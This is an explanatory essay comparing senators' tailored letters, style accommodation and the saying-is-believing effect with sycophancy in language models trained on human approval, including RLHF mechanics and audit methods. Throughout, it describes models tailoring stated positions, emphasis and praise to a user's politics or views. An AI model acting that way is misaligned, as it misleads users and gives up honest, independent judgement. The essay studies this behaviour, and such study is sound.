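# Audience Tuning and Political Pandering as Precedents for Language Models That Tailor Their Opinions

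## What it means to tailor a message, and how models are trained on approval

Speakers routinely fit their messages to the listener's known or presumed attitude, which psychologists call audience tuning. In politics, this can become pandering, which means choosing or saying what the audience favours despite having information that it is wrong or against the audience's interest. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also give different answers to different people, and since 2022 AI researchers have studied one form of this, called sycophancy. Developers train these models partly on human approval, so the older research on speakers and politicians might help to predict what the models do, provided the two situations are alike in the relevant respects.

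In early 2007, with an immigration reform bill before the US Senate, three political scientists arranged for each of the 100 senators to receive two letters from their home state, one in favour of reform and one against. Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015) report in *Explaining Explanations* that senators were as likely to answer opponents as supporters, and as likely to tell them how they had voted, but that the rest of the letter differed. Chipman (2015), in *Neil Malhotra*, a Stanford business school article about the study, gives the example of a senator who tells a pro-immigration writer about her amendment for more green cards and an anti-immigration writer about her vote for more border security money.

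Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested for similar tailoring by chatbots in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They recorded two weeks of ordinary chatbot use by 38 US students, of whom 17 called themselves liberal or very liberal and 11 conservative or very conservative. They then asked a model to explain one policy the US government could implement for immigration, once with a student's whole conversation history loaded and once without it. Each student rated how closely the two answers reflected their own political views. Unlike the senators' correspondents, the students did not state a position on immigration with the question, so any hint of their politics had to come from what they had typed during the two weeks.

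### Levels of tailoring

If a liberal and a conservative get different replies, the difference could be trivial or deceptive, depending on what changed. A workable test of deception is whether a reply leaves the listener with a false belief that the speaker had the information to prevent. The test doesn't depend on motive, so it applies to chatbots as well as senators.

**Style** covers tone, warmth, formality and vocabulary. A senator who writes plainly to one constituent and in legal terms to another misleads neither if both letters say the same things. In research on models, *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) similarly separates "substantive" sycophancy, a shift in the model's judgement, from "social" sycophancy, such as excessive praise or indirectness, which need not involve such a shift. The distinction is imperfect, because praise for a bad poem also assesses the poem, and a correction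 can be so gentle that the reader misses it.

**Emphasis** is the choice of which true things to mention. It can serve readers well, as when a constituent who cares about family reunification gets a letter about it, but it can also mislead them about the main point even when every sentence is true. In a second experiment, Grose and his co-authors gave members of the public letters modelled on the senators' replies. According to Chipman, nearly everyone who read an untailored letter could say how the senator had voted, while tailoring cut that accuracy nearly in half, even though the tailored letters also disclosed the vote.

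A chatbot's answer can emphasise one side in several ways. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) used a panel of three language models to check political answers for "selection bias", where one side's facts are missing, and "framing bias", where loaded contrasts or uneven hedging favour a side. The panel also checked for answers that treat one position as the only defensible one, or that prescribe what ought to be done beyond the evidence supplied. Answers of these last two kinds go beyond emphasis and come close to taking a position.

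**Vagueness about a position** lets a speaker avoid commitment. If a senator says "I support reform that is both fair and firm," two constituents with opposed views may each hear agreement. This is misleading if she has already decided how to vote, but not if she is undecided or openly declines to take a side, since an open refusal gives both constituents the same correct information. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) lists omitting relevant concerns and implicitly agreeing through hedging among the forms that sycophancy can take in a model.

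**The stated position** is the level people usually mean when they call a politician two-faced. If a senator tells one constituent that she supports the bill and another that she opposes it, and presents each as her settled view, she has deceived at least one of them, unless she changed her mind in between. When a user asks a chatbot for the best case for closing the border, the reply is advocacy and doesn't show what position the model would state if asked directly. The question that Jain and his co-authors used is also a weaker test than it looks. It asks for only *one* policy, so a model could describe border technology to one student and visa reform to another without contradiction. Opposite answers to "should the US admit more immigrants?" would be harder to excuse.

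**The speaker's own beliefs** can change too. Psychologists call it the saying-is-believing effect when a speaker's later memory or judgement of a subject shifts toward the message they tuned for a listener. A senator who has come to believe her tailored message is sincere, so she does not deceive in the ordinary sense, though she may still misinform. Her tailoring is also harder to detect, because her private view no longer differs from her public one. A conversation with a chatbot does not normally change the model's weights, the numbers set by training. But the chatbot's earlier answer stays in the text of the conversation, where it can influence later answers, and a memory feature can carry it into the next conversation. It is an open question whether this counts as belief.

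### Training on human preferences

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of writing until it is good at predicting what comes next. They then usually fine-tune it on examples of good answers. The next stage trains the model on human approval. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI used RLHF to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and described the method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). RLHF has four steps.

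1. **Sampled answers.** The developers take a prompt and have the model write two or more answers to it. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers differ.

2. **Human comparisons.** A person reads the answers and picks the better one. Developers ask for comparisons because, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, people are inconsistent when they hand out scores. The judge is not always the person who asked the question. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset came from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves, while on the Chatbot Arena platform real users vote on the answers they receive.

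3. **A reward model.** Asking a person about every answer would cost too much, so the developers train another language model to stand in for the raters. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a single number, *r(x, y)*. The developers adjust it until its numbers reproduce the choices that people made.

4. **Optimisation.** The language model now writes many new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in InstructGPT's case) changes the language model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

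The mathematics of the reward model is short. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a 50% chance, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Training minimises −log P for the answer the rater actually chose. If the model had that answer ahead by 2 points the penalty is about 0.13, and if it had it behind by 2 points the penalty is about 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most. The optimisation step then maximises the average of

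r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model as it stood before this step, and β sets how strongly to penalise drift from the starting point. Some such brake is useful because the reward model has only learned to judge the kinds of answer that raters compared. Developers can also go round the loop again and refit the reward model to fresh comparisons.

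Tailoring is possible because the reward depends on the prompt as well as the answer. If half of the prompts about border spending come from self-described conservatives and half from self-described liberals, and each group always prefers the answer nearer its own view, then each answer wins half the time. A reward model that ignored the descriptions could do no better than score the answers equally, for an average penalty of 0.69. A reward model that used them could push the penalty toward zero by giving the higher score to whichever answer matches the person's view. Nobody has to write "agree with the user" into the objective. The same objective would produce a model that corrects its users if raters reliably preferred being corrected.

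Current practice is more complicated than the four steps. Some developers replace some of the human judgements with AI judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mixture of reward signals covering whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. An approval-trained model is any language model that developers have adjusted to produce answers that human raters, users or a model of their preferences score highly, even if approval is only part of what the training rewards.

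### What counts as sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's views, identity or wishes at the expense of accuracy or independent judgement. The loss of accuracy or judgement matters as much to this definition as the tailoring does, and researchers took some time to settle on a similar definition.

Perez, Ringer and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, described sycophancy as tailoring responses to exploit quirks in the human evaluators, so that answers look preferable without being better. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, described it as favouring responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. That description works well for arithmetic but poorly for immigration policy, where much of the disagreement is about values. *When Helpfulness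 Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) proposes a definition that does not require a factual error. It requires a cue from the user, a response that moves toward the cue, and a resulting loss of what the paper calls epistemic integrity, roughly the model's independent judgement. Warmth and politeness alone do not qualify.

Agreement alone is not sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study only *inappropriate* agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance, so their grading method has to classify the user's claim before it classifies the response. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) points out that the boundary between sycophancy and personalisation is harder to draw. A model serves a vegetarian well by suggesting vegetarian recipes. If it gives the same person a rosier account of the evidence on diet and health than it would give a meat-eater, something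 has gone wrong, even though it used the same information in both cases.

How to detect sycophancy depends on whether the question has a known answer. If it does, one conversation can be enough. Sharma and colleagues took 15 famous poems that the chatbots could attribute correctly, attributed each to the wrong poet, and checked whether the reply repeated the user's mistake without correcting it. Confirming first that the chatbots could name the right poet makes this a good test, because it separates going along with the user from ignorance. Similarly, an official's behavior counts as pandering only if the official had better information.

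Contested political questions usually have no agreed correct answer, so researchers have to detect tailoring by comparing a model's answers with each other. A paired-prompt audit puts the same question to a model under different identity cues, such as a party label or a short biography, and compares the answers. Perez and colleagues ran an early version with 17 political questions, each preceded by one of 600 machine-written biographies, half of them of liberals and half of conservatives. A person's party has no bearing on the merits of a tariff, so the model's verdict on the tariff should not change with the party. This kind of audit cannot show which of two differing answers is distorted, and a model that gives everybody the same slanted answer will pass.

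### What the comparison with human speakers requires

The comparison between human speakers and models is about incentives and information, and it doesn't require models to have motives. Three conditions have to hold before a finding about speakers can be used to predict how models behave.

To tailor a message, a speaker needs some signal about the audience. The senators had a letter that stated the writer's view. A model may have an equally plain statement, or only a label, a biography or a memory profile. Fu and colleagues test stated opinions and identity labels separately because, with a label alone, the model has to infer what such a person would think before it can lean that way. The signal can also be weak. When Jain and colleagues had models guess the students' politics from their histories, 45% of the students rated Claude Sonnet 4's understanding of them as somewhat accurate, compared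 with 71% for GPT 4.1 Mini. Without any signal, a speaker can still flatter the average listener but cannot adjust the message to each one.

Pleasing the audience must also bring a reward, and here the parallel between politicians and models is looser. A senator hopes for votes from the people she writes to, whereas a model was rewarded during training, often by raters who will never use it. A user's approval affects the model only if the developer feeds it back into training. The prediction therefore depends on habits learned from raters carrying over to users. It also depends on raters favouring agreement, and Sharma's group and Bhattacharjee's group interpret the preference data on this rather differently. A model might also match its users for reasons unrelated to reward. Perez and colleagues note that the internet text used in early training contains many conversations between people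 who already share a view.

Finally, there must be a limit to what the audience can easily check, because otherwise tailoring would rarely benefit the speaker. Listeners may be unable to tell whether a claim is true, as when a rater compares two well-written answers that disagree about something outside the rater's knowledge. Or they may be unable to see what the speaker tells other people. The senators' correspondents each saw one letter, and a chatbot user normally sees one conversation. But a model's answers to different people are much easier to compare than a senator's. Grose and his co-authors needed willing letter-writers in every state to get one pair of replies per senator, while anyone with access to a chatbot can change a line of the user's biography and ask again.

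## How speakers adjust their style to listeners

Style is usually the most harmless thing a speaker can tailor, and linguists have measured it in some detail. Much of their work draws on communication accommodation theory, which is meant to explain why people adjust their accent, speed, vocabulary and pauses to their listener, and how listeners react. The handbook entry *Accommodation theory* traces the theory to studies by the social psychologist Howard Giles and his colleagues in the early 1970s.

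**Convergence** is speaking more like the listener, as when a lawyer drops the jargon for a client who speaks plainly. **Divergence** is speaking less like the listener, as when a Scot broadens her accent because a Londoner has made fun of it. **Over-accommodation** is adjusting more than the listener wants or needs, as when younger adults speak slowly and in very simple sentences to old people, which they often do even with those who show no sign of confusion.

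Researchers usually attribute convergence to a wish for approval or for efficient communication, and *Mark My Words! Linguistic Style Accommodation in Social Media* (2011) notes that the wish for approval need not be conscious. Divergence often marks group membership. Some convergence may have no social motive, because people tend to reuse words and constructions they have just heard, an effect called priming. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, point out that priming should produce convergence toward every kind of speech, whereas under accommodation theory, people should converge more toward high-status speech.

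### Audience design

Allan Bell (1984) argued in *Language style as audience design* that a speaker's style depends mainly on who is listening. Many linguists in the 1970s had thought it depended on attention, so that people spoke more formally the more closely they monitored themselves. Bell sorted listeners into four roles.

| Listener | Speaker knows they are there | Accepted as part of the conversation | Spoken to directly |
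|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Auditor | Yes | Yes | No |
| Overhearer | Yes | No | No |
| Eavesdropper | No | No | No |

Bell hypothesized that each role affects the speaker less than the one above it, and that eavesdroppers have no effect because the speaker doesn't know about them. He drew on recordings that other linguists had made for different purposes. One Hawaiian man, whom the linguist Derek Bickerton called Sailor, shifted three grammatical features toward standard English by an average of 62% when he talked alone with Bickerton rather than with a friend. When Bickerton joined a group of Sailor's friends, the average shift was 29%. In a Swedish study of twelve dialect features, the corresponding averages were 28% and 12%. Bell wondered whether the effect might halve again for overhearers, but called this "pure supposition" because nobody had the data.

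Public figures often have all these listeners at once. Bell's example is Jimmy Carter, who used some coarse language about lust at the end of a *Playboy* interview during the 1976 presidential campaign. His words suited the interviewer and probably the magazine's readers, but the rest of the country overheard them, including religious supporters who would not have read the magazine.

### The newsreaders and the travel agent

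Bell's own evidence came from a random sample of 35 hours of radio news that he recorded in Auckland in 1974. New Zealand's public broadcaster ran several stations from the same studios, and a newsreader might alternate between them in a day. Station YA, the National Programme, had an older and higher-status audience, while ZB aimed at middle-aged people and their families. Bell compared four newsreaders who worked on both, counting how often they voiced the *t* between vowels, which makes "writer" sound more like "rider". All four used the more standard, unvoiced *t* more often on YA.

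This is close to a controlled experiment. The speaker, the studio and the kind of news stayed the same, and there is no obvious reason for all four newsreaders to have paid more attention to their speech on one station. But it doesn't quite isolate the wish to please listeners, because station managers were listening too. Each newsreader also stayed close to the station's average, which suggests a house style.

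Other features followed the same pattern across stations. News reports often drop the article in phrases such as "the Finance Minister Bill English". In his later retrospective, *Leaving Home*, Bell reports that the article was dropped in none of 47 cases on the BBC bulletins rebroadcast in Auckland, 1 of 60 on the National Programme, 3 of 45 on ZB, and 10 of 43 on the youth music station ZM. These figures compare whole stations, and the choice may be the writer's as much as the newsreader's. In his thesis, *The language of radio news in Auckland*, Bell found that all five features he examined correlated strongly with the audience's characteristics.

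The YA newsreaders moved toward Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England. Most of their listeners did not speak it but thought it was right for a broadcaster. So a speaker who wants approval may shift toward a style that listeners admire but do not use themselves.

Nikolas Coupland recorded an assistant in a Cardiff travel agency talking to clients from six occupational classes, and found that she adjusted her pronunciation to the client. The clients' rate of voicing the *t* between vowels ranged from 0% among professionals to 80% among unskilled workers. The assistant voiced it 26% of the time with professionals and 67% with unskilled workers. Her lowest rate, 12%, was with the class just below the professionals.

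Bell measured her shifts from the way she spoke to clients of her own class. In 20 comparisons, covering four features and five other classes, she converged in twelve, overshot the client's own level in four, and diverged in four. With the three lower classes, she moved about 55% of the way toward the clients' level on average. With the two higher classes, her shifts were small and inconsistent. This doesn't fit well with the expectation that people mainly converge upward, but she was trying to win business, which Bell thought was an important part of the explanation.

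The 55% depends on his choice of starting point. The assistant dropped her *h*'s 60% of the time with her colleagues, even when talking about work, compared with at most 35% with any class of client. Some of her apparent convergence toward working-class clients may therefore be a return to her ordinary speech when she is less guarded.

Speakers can also adjust to a listener's identity rather than to the listener's speech. Leslie Beebe had Thai speakers talk to two speakers of standard Thai, one of whom was ethnically Chinese. With the ethnically Chinese listener, they shifted toward Chinese-influenced vowels and away from the listener's actual pronunciation. A paired-prompt audit tests for a similar error in models.

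### How listeners judge it

In 2014 Soliz and Giles reviewed 149 articles on accommodation published between 1973 and 2010 and meta-analysed a subset (k = 76, N = 18,382). According to *Characterising the Linguistic Chameleon*, they found that accommodation is reliably associated with positive evaluations of the speaker, the communication and the relationship, and non-accommodation with negative ones. This supports the idea that convergence brings a reward, but an association can't show whether accommodation causes the positive evaluations. People who already like a speaker may be more likely to perceive that the speaker has adapted to them.

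Bell cites work by Giles and Philip Smith in which listeners reacted badly to speakers who converged too much, apparently because it felt patronising or ingratiating. Imitating somebody's dialect is especially risky, since it can look like mockery or rest on a stereotype. Listeners don't always mind divergence either, as the YA audience's taste for Received Pronunciation shows. If people judge chatbots in the same way, they should rate some matching highly, mark down too much of it, and sometimes prefer a prestige style to their own.

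### Convergence by language models

Language models pick up their users' wording, often more than people would. In *Do language models accommodate their users?*, Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025) had 16 models replace some of one speaker's turns in everyday dialogues, film scripts and radio interviews, then compared each model's reply with what the human had said at the same point. The models reused words from the preceding turn significantly more than the humans did in 79% of the combinations of model and dataset, and matched its length more closely in 62.5%. This excess was less common for function words, such as pronouns and articles, and for proper nouns.

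Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, looked at real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. Her measure for a word or word class is

P(reply contains it | preceding message contained it) − P(reply contains it).

In the English conversations, ChatGPT scored 0.442 on common nouns, meaning that it was 44 percentage points more likely than usual to use one of these nouns when the user had just used it. Users scored 0.141 for repeating ChatGPT's nouns. For function words, ChatGPT scored 0.068 and users scored 0.035. People giving technical help in an online Ubuntu forum, a similar job, scored only 0.103 on nouns, so the need to repeat a user's nouns when answering probably doesn't fully explain ChatGPT's score. The conversations date from the GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 period, so the numbers may not hold for current chatbots.

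Neither result shows that training on approval causes the matching. Blevins and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to act as assistants, generally converged less than models that had only learned to predict text, except in repeating proper nouns. Much of the matching may therefore come from learning to predict text, since text usually continues in the same style. Matching of this kind resembles priming more than an attempt to win approval.

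Kou and colleagues separated the training stages. They worked with ten families of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage, including one after direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They wrote 287 requests and rendered each in standard American English and in several other varieties, among them British English, African American English, Singlish (the English of everyday speech in Singapore), and informal and formal registers. Their convergence ratio is

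(D(replies to the variety) − D(replies to standard English)) / (D(requests in the variety) − D(requests in standard English)),

where D is the share of places in a text where a feature of the variety could occur and does. A ratio of 1 means that the replies differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means that they don't differ. Text copied from the request doesn't count.

In OLMo-2-7B, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.171 before this further training to 0.120 after fine-tuning on example answers, and to 0.058 after preference training with DPO. Preference training reduced convergence on informal style in all ten model families and on British spelling in nine. Models barely converged on dialect grammar even before the further training. OLMo-2-7B's ratio for African American English started at 0.022 and fell to nearly zero. The exception was formal style, which models kept using when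 answering formal requests.

On these features, then, preference training mostly weakens style-matching, contrary to what a simple approval account would predict. Bell's work on service jobs suggests a way to reconcile this finding with that account. He argued that where encounters are brief, staff settle on a house style that suits the institution's usual client. In William Labov's study of three New York department stores, sales staff pronounced their *r*'s differently depending on the store, even though Labov was the customer every time. A chatbot that answers nearly everyone in standard English could also have a house style, shaped by what raters generally approve of. But it could equally have learned this style from example answers written in standard English, and the drop at the fine-tuning stage suggests that it partly did.

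Some evidence suggests that preference training treats varieties of English differently, even though the models' replies are uniform. After adjusting for how likely each reply already was, Kou's group found that the DPO step favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten model families. But they added this test after registering their plan, and the registered analysis pointed the same way in nine families but gave a clear result in only two. The ordering by prestige also existed before the further training began, at least in OLMo-2-7B.

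Preference data can strengthen convergence if enough of it rewards matching. When the researchers added 60,000 pairs that favoured replies in African American English or Singlish, making up a third of the training pairs for a small OLMo model, convergence rose by an average of 0.043 on features left out of the added pairs. Adding 1,000, 5,000 or 20,000 pairs had no detectable effect. With 60,000 added pairs, the model also over-accommodated. It used some dialect with standard-English users, and in one run its Singlish replies used the trained features at more than nine times the user's own rate. In the original OLMo-2-7B data, only 0.81% of prompts triggered the dialect detectors, so ordinary preference training had provided very little reward for matching dialect.

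### Does matching style mean matching opinions?

Coupland and Bell counted features of speech, and the model studies counted words, spellings and grammatical features. None of these studies measured whether speakers or models that matched someone's style also changed their positions.

Adjusting style and tailoring opinions are plausibly connected. The same wish for approval could encourage both, and the same cue could trigger both, since a user's spelling or dialect may hint at their politics as well as their background. But dropping an *h* commits the travel agent to nothing, whereas telling each client that a different airline is the safest would be dishonest. People also adjust features of their speech independently. *Mark My Words!* cites a study in which women talking to men became more like them in their pauses but less like them in their laughter. And the senators who tailored their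 letters were no less open with opponents about their votes.

The inference looks even weaker for models. Preference training makes most of them match informal style less, though it may make them agree more with users' opinions. A model's style-matching score is therefore poor evidence either way about whether it is sycophantic.

A direct test would ask a model the same political question in several dialects and registers, with no other identity cue, and record the style and position of each answer. Researchers could then repeat the test with an instruction to reply in standard English. If the model's positions still varied with the user's dialect, style matching would not explain the variation, and the model would be treating dialect as a cue to the user's identity.

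## Coming to believe what one said to please a listener

Tailoring a report to a listener can change what the speaker later remembers. The psychologists Higgins and Rholes demonstrated this "saying-is-believing" effect in 1978. If language models showed a similar effect, a model trained to tell each user what that user wants to hear might also change the answers it gives to people who have revealed nothing about themselves.

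### Remembering the message instead of the facts

In the standard experiment, participants read a short description of a person they have never met. *Shared Reality* (Higgins, Rossignac-Milon and Echterhoff, 2021) gives the example of Michael, who sees things through once he decides to do them, however long or hard they prove, and rarely changes his mind "even when it might well be better if he did." The description leaves it unclear whether Michael is persistent or stubborn.

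The experimenter then asks participants to describe Michael, without naming him, to a listener who knows him and has to pick him out of a group. Some participants learn that the listener somewhat likes Michael, and others that the listener somewhat dislikes him. Nobody asks them to agree with the listener, and an even-handed description would be enough to identify Michael. Yet participants tend to write that he is persistent if the listener likes him and stubborn if the listener dislikes him.

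Later, the experimenter asks participants to recall the original passage as accurately as they can. Coders who don't know which listener a participant had rate the tone of each message and each recollection, usually from −5 to +5. Although everyone read the same passage, participants who wrote for the friendly listener tend to remember Michael more favorably than those who wrote for the hostile one, a difference called the recall bias.

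*Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory* (Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll, 2005) reports that in the 1978 study, the memory bias did not appear when participants expected to write a message but never did, so knowing the listener's attitude was not enough to produce it. Among those who did write one, the bias was present even when they first tried to recall the passage two weeks later.

The experiment measures memory, which falls a little short of belief. Echterhoff and colleagues preferred a memory test because people can correct an opinion they suspect is biased but are less likely to think of correcting a memory. But a distorted memory can harm judgement for a long time, because someone who remembers only Michael's stubbornness no longer has the evidence that would let her reconsider.

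### Why the listener has to be trusted

Higgins and Rholes first attributed the bias to the labels participants used. Once a participant has called Michael stubborn, the word influences how she reconstructs the passage. Memory research gives this account some support, since people remember what they wrote better than what they read, and the participant also wrote her message more recently than she read the passage. On this purely cognitive account, her reason for choosing the word should make no difference to the bias.

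Higgins later proposed that the reason does matter. In his theory, a shared reality is the feeling that another person shares one's view of something and that the view is therefore true. People seek it because they want to connect with the other person and to know what Michael is really like. The theory predicts that a speaker will come to believe her own message only when both motives are present.

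The two accounts differ on what happens when speakers tune their messages for some other reason, which Echterhoff and three co-authors tested in 2008. They offered some participants money for tuning their messages and told others to amuse themselves by exaggerating. In Higgins and colleagues' chart of the results, messages for the two kinds of listener differed in tone by 2.1 points with the standard instructions, 4.2 with payment and 8.4 with entertainment. Only participants with the standard instructions showed a recall bias. If labels alone caused the bias, it should have been strongest in the entertainment group, whose messages were the most exaggerated.

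The 2005 experiments had already shown that writing a biased message was not enough to bias the writer's recall. Participants wrote their messages and then heard whether the listener had identified the right person. Their recall was biased after they heard of a success but not after they heard of a failure. Because this feedback came after the writing, it could not have affected the messages.

The listener's group also mattered. German students who wrote for a Turkish student at a German institution tuned their messages, but their memories did not shift to match. Echterhoff and colleagues found that trust in the listener's judgement of other people accounted for differences of this kind, while the speaker's mood did not. Such results also count against explaining the effect by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own views. Higgins and colleagues argue that tuning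 a message for an out-group should cause more of this discomfort, and so a larger memory bias.

An out-group listener can gain this kind of authority. In four experiments published in 2017, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins found that the recall bias was larger if the speaker actually produced a message, if the person described belonged to the listener's own group, or if three out-group members held the same opinion rather than one. When all three conditions were met, the bias was as large as with an in-group listener.

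An earlier study by Todorov (2002), which Echterhoff and colleagues discuss, fits the theory less well. Some participants were explicitly and prominently told to describe the person in a way that suited the audience. This removed the effect on their impressions of the person but not on their memories. People who know they are tailoring a message on instruction may therefore keep their own opinion while their memory still shifts.

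### Two listeners who disagree

A senator who answers letters from both sides of an immigration debate tunes her message to each side. If each message distorted her memory, the distortions might cancel out, or the later one might outweigh the earlier one.

In *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022) had 151 Columbia University students each read about a student called James and describe him to two listeners, one who liked him and one who disliked him, in random order. About ten minutes after the second message, participants heard that one listener had identified James correctly and the other had not. The researchers chose the successful listener at random.

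Participants tuned both messages to the listener. The first averaged 1.62 for the listener who liked James and −0.41 for the one who disliked him, and the second averaged 1.74 and −0.97. Their recall then depended on which listener had apparently understood them. It averaged 0.66 when that was the listener who liked James and −0.01 when it was the one who disliked him. The order of the messages made no significant difference.

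The gap of 0.67 is a little under half a standard deviation, and the feedback accounted for about 5% of the variation in recall (partial η² = .05). The average after the hostile listener's success was almost exactly neutral, so participants did not come to remember James as a bad person. The tone of the message did not explain the link between feedback and memory, although it had in some earlier studies. Pinelli and colleagues suggest that a speaker who has given two opposed messages has no consistent message to remember, so she relies on the opinion of the listener she trusts. But they did not measure trust, and they acknowledge that the feedback might simply have reminded participants of one listener's attitude.

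A week later, 109 of the participants recalled the description again, and no effect remained. That was fewer than the 142 people the researchers had calculated they needed for the first test, but the estimated effect was also close to zero. In the 1978 study, by contrast, the bias appeared after two weeks, but those participants had written only one message and were recalling the description for the first time. A 1991 experiment by McCann, Higgins and Fondacaro also used two listeners with opposed views. A week afterwards, participants' attitudes to the person described leaned toward the view of whichever listener had come last.

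The immediate result suggests that a politician's memory might shift toward the views of supporters whose approval she could see, even if she had written just as warmly to their opponents. But a senator usually has an opinion about immigration already, unlike the students, who had no opinion of James before they started.

### How reliable the effect is

Most of this evidence comes from a small group of researchers, and the newer studies by others do not agree well with one another.

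Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, asked Japanese undergraduates to describe a laptop to a group of six people who had rated it well or badly. Among the 51 participants they analysed, the group's attitude had no overall effect on the messages, the recall or the later impressions. Messages and impressions followed the group's attitude only when participants saw the group as close-knit and trusted its judgement. Recall did not follow it even then, though the coders agreed only moderately about the tone of the recollections, which could have hidden an effect. The sample is also very small for the finding about messages and impressions, which depends on three factors at once.

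In China, Yin and Liu (2025), in *The Influence of Communication Modality on the "Saying-Is-Believing" Effect*, analysed data from 70 students who described one person by typing and another face to face. Both messages and recall followed the listener's attitude. The reported effect on recall was 0.89, compared with .05 on the same scale in the Columbia study. It was also larger than the effect on the messages (0.65), which is odd if composing the message is what distorts the memory. The listeners were confederates of the experimenters, and in the face-to-face condition they used expressions and gestures that fitted their supposed attitude. This could have strengthened the effect, but it seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the result should be replicated before anyone relies on the figure.

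Another weakness is that the method depends on participants believing in an imaginary listener or a confederate's act, and researchers exclude those who don't. Pinelli and colleagues excluded 36 people, about a fifth of those they tested. If people who doubt the story are also less easily influenced, excluding them makes the effect look larger than it is.

The largest recent study in this tradition, *If you agree with me, it must be true* (Masi, Lamers and Echterhoff, 2026), tested how agreement affects the person who receives it. In four experiments, the last preregistered, a total of 1,342 participants chose between similarly qualified job applicants and then saw whether a fictitious partner had made the same choice. When the partner agreed, participants later credited the chosen applicant with more good traits relative to the rejected one. This supports the idea that agreement makes an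 opinion feel truer, but it provides little evidence about speakers who tune their own messages. The saying-is-believing effect itself does not appear to have had a large preregistered replication across many laboratories.

So the recall bias is probably real under favourable conditions, but its typical size is uncertain and its duration even more so.

### Arguing against one's own view

Dissonance researchers have studied speakers who already hold an opinion. In induced-compliance experiments, participants argue for a position they oppose, and researchers then measure whether their attitudes have changed. According to dissonance theory, people who felt free to refuse should change more, because they can't blame the instruction for what they wrote.

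Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this in 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations with only ten people in each condition. They recruited 4,898 participants and included 3,822 in the main analysis.

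In most laboratories, the students learned that their university was considering a substantial rise in tuition fees. Some had to write arguments in favor of the rise, supposedly for the committee that would decide. Experimenters told one group of these writers to begin, and reminded another that the choice to write was completely theirs. A third group, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for a future committee to examine. Everyone then rated their support for the fee rise from 1 to 9.

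| Essay | Reminder of free choice | Average support for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| For the unpopular policy | Yes | 2.60 |
| For the unpopular policy | No | 2.66 |
| On other policies | Yes | 2.14 |

The reminder made people feel freer, by about two points on a 9-point scale, but had no detectable effect on their attitudes (d = −0.03). Writing the essay shifted attitudes by about half a point (d = 0.26). The writers did not, on average, come to believe what they had written, and they remained firmly opposed to the policy.

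Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, report an objection by Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones that the low-choice group rated its freedom near the middle of the scale, so its members may have felt free enough to experience dissonance. The replication team answered that low-choice groups in nine earlier studies had given even higher ratings, and researchers had still counted those studies as support for the theory. The team also listed the sample sizes in earlier studies, which were often only 10 to 25 people per condition.

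Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, reanalysed the data according to how free each participant reported feeling. Participants who wrote against their own view moved toward the position they had argued only if they reported high freedom. This fits the original theory, but the analysis was exploratory and no longer compared randomly assigned groups. Sleegers and colleagues point out that students with strong views might both feel less free to argue the other side and be less likely to change their minds.

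If choice isn't responsible, writing the arguments might be. People who search for reasons to raise fees may find some they had not considered, a process called self-persuasion, which Vaidis and colleagues could not rule out. The writers reported more discomfort than the third group, as dissonance theory predicts. But among those reminded of their freedom, the more uncomfortable writers supported the policy less, the opposite of what we would expect if discomfort drives the change.

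Competitive debating allows a test outside the laboratory because organisers assign sides at random. Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, surveyed debaters at international competitions and found that their factual beliefs shifted toward the side they had to argue, as did their confidence in that side's position. The effects were smaller than in laboratory studies, but they persisted after an hour of exchanging arguments and when the reward for accurate answers was ten times larger. Their persistence under the larger reward makes it unlikely that the debaters were only pretending to believe their side.

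The debaters also complicate the lesson of the payment experiment. They knew that their sides were assigned at random and they argued in order to win, but having this obvious outside reason for what they said did not fully protect their beliefs. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a paid participant only had to slant a few sentences about a stranger, while a debater had to build a case. An outside reward may keep speakers from trusting a description they slanted, but give them little protection against arguments they worked out themselves.

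### What training on tailored answers might do to a model

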